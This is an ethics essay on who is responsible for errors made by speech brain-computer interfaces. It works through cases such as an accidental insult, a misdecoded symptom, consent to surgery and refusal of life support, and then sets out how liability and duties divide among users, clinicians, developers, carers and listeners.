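*A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* (Rainey, 2023) describes a less obvious threat to ownership. Experienced users may choose words because the device handles them well. If the device often decodes "I feel bad" as "I feel mad", a user might learn to say "I feel ill" instead. That choice partly reflects the decoder's limits, so it is weaker evidence of how he would naturally express himself. The loss is small when the meaning survives, and people speaking a foreign language make similar compromises, but it is larger when he wants to be funny or furious and the device decodes only bland words reliably.

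### An unintended insult

Suppose the man's daughter gives a speech at her graduation, and he tries to tell her, "Your speech was moving." The screen shows "Your speech was boring", and he selects the button that speaks it before noticing the error. He may have been careless, since he could have read the sentence more carefully, but he would say at once that he didn't mean it. His daughter might reasonably wish he had checked, but she shouldn't resent him as if he had found her speech boring.

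If a speech decoder produces an insult and the user then says nothing, his silence shows very little for the first half-minute, because he may still be correcting the sentence. Repeating what he meant to say would be quicker, but only if he has noticed the mistake and the listener is still paying attention. If she asks whether he meant it and he looks up for yes, he has endorsed the insult. If she never asks, she can't tell whether he agreed with the sentence, failed to notice it or was too tired to correct it.

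With a streaming voice, he would have heard "boring" when she did. He could apologise, but he couldn't have prevented the remark by reading more carefully. The only earlier choice he might have to answer for is using that voice when he knew a mistake could hurt someone.

### A wrong symptom

ALS weakens the diaphragm, and breathlessness when lying flat can be a reason to start using a ventilator at night. Suppose the man tries to tell his neurologist, "I can't breathe lying down." The decoder misses one sound and produces "I can breathe lying down." He releases the sentence, and the neurologist postpones his breathing tests for three months.

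The mistake is at most partly the user's, although the view that he endorses each output seems to make it his. He released the sentence, though a missing "t" is easy to overlook. But the neurologist decided to postpone the tests, and the advisory model applies to her decision as usual. The decoded sentence is one piece of evidence, which she can check independently by measuring his breathing, asking his family how he sleeps, or asking him a question he can answer with his eyes.

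She is therefore responsible for relying on one sentence when a mistake could leave him short of breath, but not for the decoder's error. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that conversation partners ask additional questions to validate some answers. The man may have left the sentence uncorrected only because he thought she had understood him, so she shouldn't count the lack of a correction as a second report that he can breathe comfortably.

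### Consent to surgery

A surgeon offers the man an operation to insert a feeding tube and explains the risks. The screen shows "I understand the risks and I want to go ahead." Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether such consent is valid when a language model has contributed to the message.

Stock phrases are weak evidence here because a language model learns them from many examples and may complete one from a poor signal. A decoder is much less likely to produce a specific answer by accident. If the man says that he chokes on his breakfast most mornings and wants the tube before his breathing gets worse, the surgeon has good evidence that he understands the choice.

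A signal that doesn't depend on speech decoding also helps. Suppose the decoder reverses the meaning of one answer in 50, and people misread his eye movements one time in 50. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one answer in 2,500. Asking him to repeat the sentence through the decoder helps less, because the language model may make the same mistake again. *Recommendations for promoting user agency* proposes a highly reliable control signal for endorsing messages when the stakes are high. It could be an eye movement or an attempted hand movement, which the speech implant can detect and distinguish from attempted speech.

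None of these checks helps if he misunderstood the operation, because he would confirm the wrong decision twice. The surgeon still has to find out what he has understood, as with any patient. This can become circular for someone who has no other way to communicate, since he may have to prove that he is competent through the device whose reliability is in doubt. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that people have also proposed speech BCIs as a tool for assessing or restoring the capacity to consent.

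A patient has to give consent, and failing to correct a decoded sentence doesn't count as giving it. If the screen shows "go ahead" and the patient doesn't object, he may be looking at the surgeon instead of the screen.

### Refusal of life support

Some years later, when the man depends on a ventilator, the screen shows, "I want this to stop." Every word is what he tried to say, but "this" could be the ventilator, the pain in his back or an alarm that has been sounding for ten minutes. As with the remark at the conference, having the right words doesn't settle what he is doing by saying them.

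He may also have been thinking aloud, and a decoded moment of despair is not a decision to die. People need to consider frightening options privately before they choose, and van Stuijvenberg and colleagues worry that people won't feel free to do so if a device might voice their thoughts.

A doctor who removes the ventilator because of a misunderstanding can't undo the mistake. Asking the man what he means, and asking again the next day, does little harm by comparison. But if the man really is refusing the ventilator, each further demand for proof prolongs a treatment he doesn't want. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues say that lower expectations of a device shouldn't lead listeners to reject what a user has repeatedly confirmed. They don't say how many confirmations are enough, which probably depends on how clear and consistent the man's replies are.

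If he doesn't respond when the doctor asks about the ventilator, his silence neither confirms nor withdraws the refusal. He might be asleep, upset or unable to operate the device. Some people with late-stage ALS can no longer use an eye tracker, and a person who loses all eye movement also loses the easiest independent check. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite one person in that state who could still control a BCI through sound feedback, but only intermittently. If such a user doesn't answer, the reason could easily be trouble controlling the BCI rather than a change of mind.

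### Accepting a near miss

Suppose the man has waited two hours at the clinic and starts to complain. The screen shows, "I'm tired of treatment." He meant something more like "I'm tired of all these appointments", but the sentence seems close enough, so he moves on. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user thinking, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!"

The language model may have put the patient's vague feeling into words, as a friend sometimes does. Maslen and Rainey accept that people can own words they didn't choose. But the patient may also have accepted a stronger statement than he intended because it was already on the screen. He approves the sentence in both cases, so his approval doesn't show which happened. If the neurologist asks what he means, and he says he hates the waiting room but wants to keep taking his medicine, the sentence didn't represent him.

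That he didn't correct the sentence mainly shows he thought the difference wasn't worth the effort. A minute is a long time to spend correcting a complaint about a waiting room, but not if the neurologist is about to stop his medicine. He can't judge this well unless he knows what the listener will do with the sentence.

Near misses may also accumulate. Maslen and Rainey note that people sometimes learn what they believe by hearing themselves say it, and a decoder can suggest content that the user then experiences as their own. If the user marks a near miss as correct, it may also become training data. The user's speech could gradually move towards the model's phrasing even if they would not reject any single sentence. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that writing assistants raise the same concern, so it isn't a reason to single out people who need a BCI to talk.

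### Effort, influence and speed

Checking every decoded sentence is demanding for a paralysed user. He may be ill or exhausted, and correcting a sentence takes longer than producing it. If other people treat every uncorrected sentence as endorsed, he has to catch the errors of software he didn't build. He could become a liability sink, much like a clinician who has to approve outputs without the means to examine them.

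Correction tools can also influence the user, since a language model suggests the replacements. A model trained on the user's own writing might suit them better. In interviews that van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe, potential users wanted a model that let them communicate in familiar ways, especially with partners and family. Some also worried that a personalised model might reveal too much about them.

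Stricter confirmation would reduce some of these risks but slow him down. *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control* (Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert, 2024) describes a general conflict between a system's speed and how clearly its output belongs to the user. A pause before every sentence may be fine for a consent form, but it can ruin a joke. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues add that continuous review would need even faster decoding, which would probably require more prediction by the language model. Trying to give the user more control in this way could therefore increase the model's influence.

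*Recommendations for promoting user agency* makes the best case for accepting the language model's influence on decoded speech. Decoding is much less accurate without a language model, so someone who refused to use one would express less of what they mean. On this view, limiting the model to protect users' control would often leave them with less control over what they communicate.

This is persuasive for most sentences, but a higher average can conceal losses. Suppose a decoder gets 40 of 100 sentences right without a language model and 85 with one. The model might have corrected 50 sentences and introduced errors into 5 that were already right. Most users would gladly accept that, but those 5 are likely to include unusual statements, and the user still needs a way to insist on them.

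The same paper limits its argument to models that correct what the user has tried to say. If a model instead completes sentences before the user has tried to say them, greater speed no longer implies greater accuracy. The paper recommends letting users choose the balance between speed and accuracy, including how much weight the language model has, and change it with the context. A user could chat quickly with friends and switch to slower, more careful decoding for legal testimony.

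### Liability of users and makers

Early legal analysis of BCIs mainly concerned movement. INTERFACES, an international research project, summarises a 2018 paper by Bublitz, Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich on who is liable when a BCI harms someone. Working mostly from European civil law, they concluded that users will usually be responsible, even if a computer controlled the harmful event and relied on a self-learning algorithm. A user can be negligent simply by deploying a machine when it is foreseeable that it may behave unpredictably. They thought strict liability was the right standard in tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs.

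Bublitz and colleagues also noted that after an accident, it may be impossible to tell whether the person or the BCI started a movement. Under strict liability, a pedestrian whose leg is broken by a brain-controlled wheelchair gets compensation either way.

The reasoning fits speech less well. A wheelchair can injure a stranger who had no chance to question its movement, whereas a listener can often ask what a sentence meant. The user may also be the one harmed, as in the case of the breathing tests. A person who can't otherwise speak can avoid the risk only by staying silent. Bublitz and colleagues drew on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities to suggest reconsidering negligence liability for BCIs that restore lost abilities. That would help users less if they remained strictly liable for the same harms.

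The maker may be liable too, but the EU's new product liability directive compensates only certain harms, including physical injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, and damaged property. The man might have a claim if the missing "t" made his breathing dangerously worse, but his daughter would have no claim for feeling hurt for an afternoon.

He would still have to show that the decoder was defective. One wrong word probably wouldn't be enough, because nobody is entitled to expect perfect decoding from a system with a known error rate. The developer would find a claim much harder to defend if it had shipped an update that regularly dropped words like "not".

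Proof is harder if the decoder keeps learning, because the version that made the mistake may have existed for only one person on one day. The fault could lie in the original software, a wrong rating, a shifted electrode or a change in his brain. The directive lets courts consider a product's ability to learn when they assess defects, but its rules are easier to apply to a stable product with an identifiable fault. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues say it can be hard at first to tell whether an error came from the user's signals or the decoder. If the decoder used to work well, later errors may indicate that the signals have changed.

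### Dividing the duties

The user is the only person who can endorse a decoded sentence, but that doesn't make the user responsible for everything that affects it. The sources support roughly this division:

| Party | What they can control | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| User | When to use the device, and which messages to accept | Content they endorse, and risks they knowingly take |
| Implanting and follow-up clinicians | Whether the device suits the patient, and continuing care | Authorising the system, preparing the user and their own treatment decisions |
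| Developer | The decoder, the language model and the controls | Accurate decoding, a reliable way to start and stop speech, and usable correction |
| Carers, speech therapists and technicians | Setup, training and help with settings | Fitting the device to the user without choosing the user's words |
| Listeners | How they interpret and act on what they hear | Asking when it matters, and accepting a confirmed answer |

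The user's share of responsibility should depend on what he can do. A user who turns on automatic speech before a funeral, knowing that it picks up stray thoughts, has risked hurting other people's feelings. But leaving an error on the screen isn't negligent if he can no longer operate the correction menu.

Clinicians authorise the device much as they authorise an insulin controller, without approving each output. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite a warning that users need to be prepared for performance to change with their disease or their electrodes. Someone also has to notice these changes. In 2023, *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* reported that calibration required constant oversight by specialised engineers. The home user's system now does most of its calibration itself, which gives him more independence, but an engineer may not be there to notice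 if he accepts the same mistake for weeks.

Developers have the most influence over whether users can endorse their decoded speech. Maslen and Rainey ask developers to provide a clear command to start speaking, enough guidance control for users to express themselves, and a veto. Bublitz and colleagues encourage researchers, engineers and physicians to set standards for permissible uses and risks, which courts could consult. A developer that offers only instant speech, with no way to stop it, can't reasonably blame the user for failing to catch an error.

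Speech therapists adapt other communication aids to individual patients, and *Recommendations for promoting user agency* says this makes people less likely to abandon them. With a speech BCI, a therapist or carer might help the user choose the voice, save common phrases or decide how much the language model should adapt to his habits. These choices affect how he sounds to everyone he knows, so the helper should find out what he wants. A carer who selects the "speak" button for him needs to know that he wants the sentence spoken.

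Listeners have the easiest job, but they can undermine everyone else's work. A nurse may act on a decoding error if she treats every odd sentence as the patient's considered view, but if she blames the decoder whenever he complains, his complaints have no effect. If he says that the night staff are rough with him and confirms it with his eyes, she should respond as she would to any other patient who said it.
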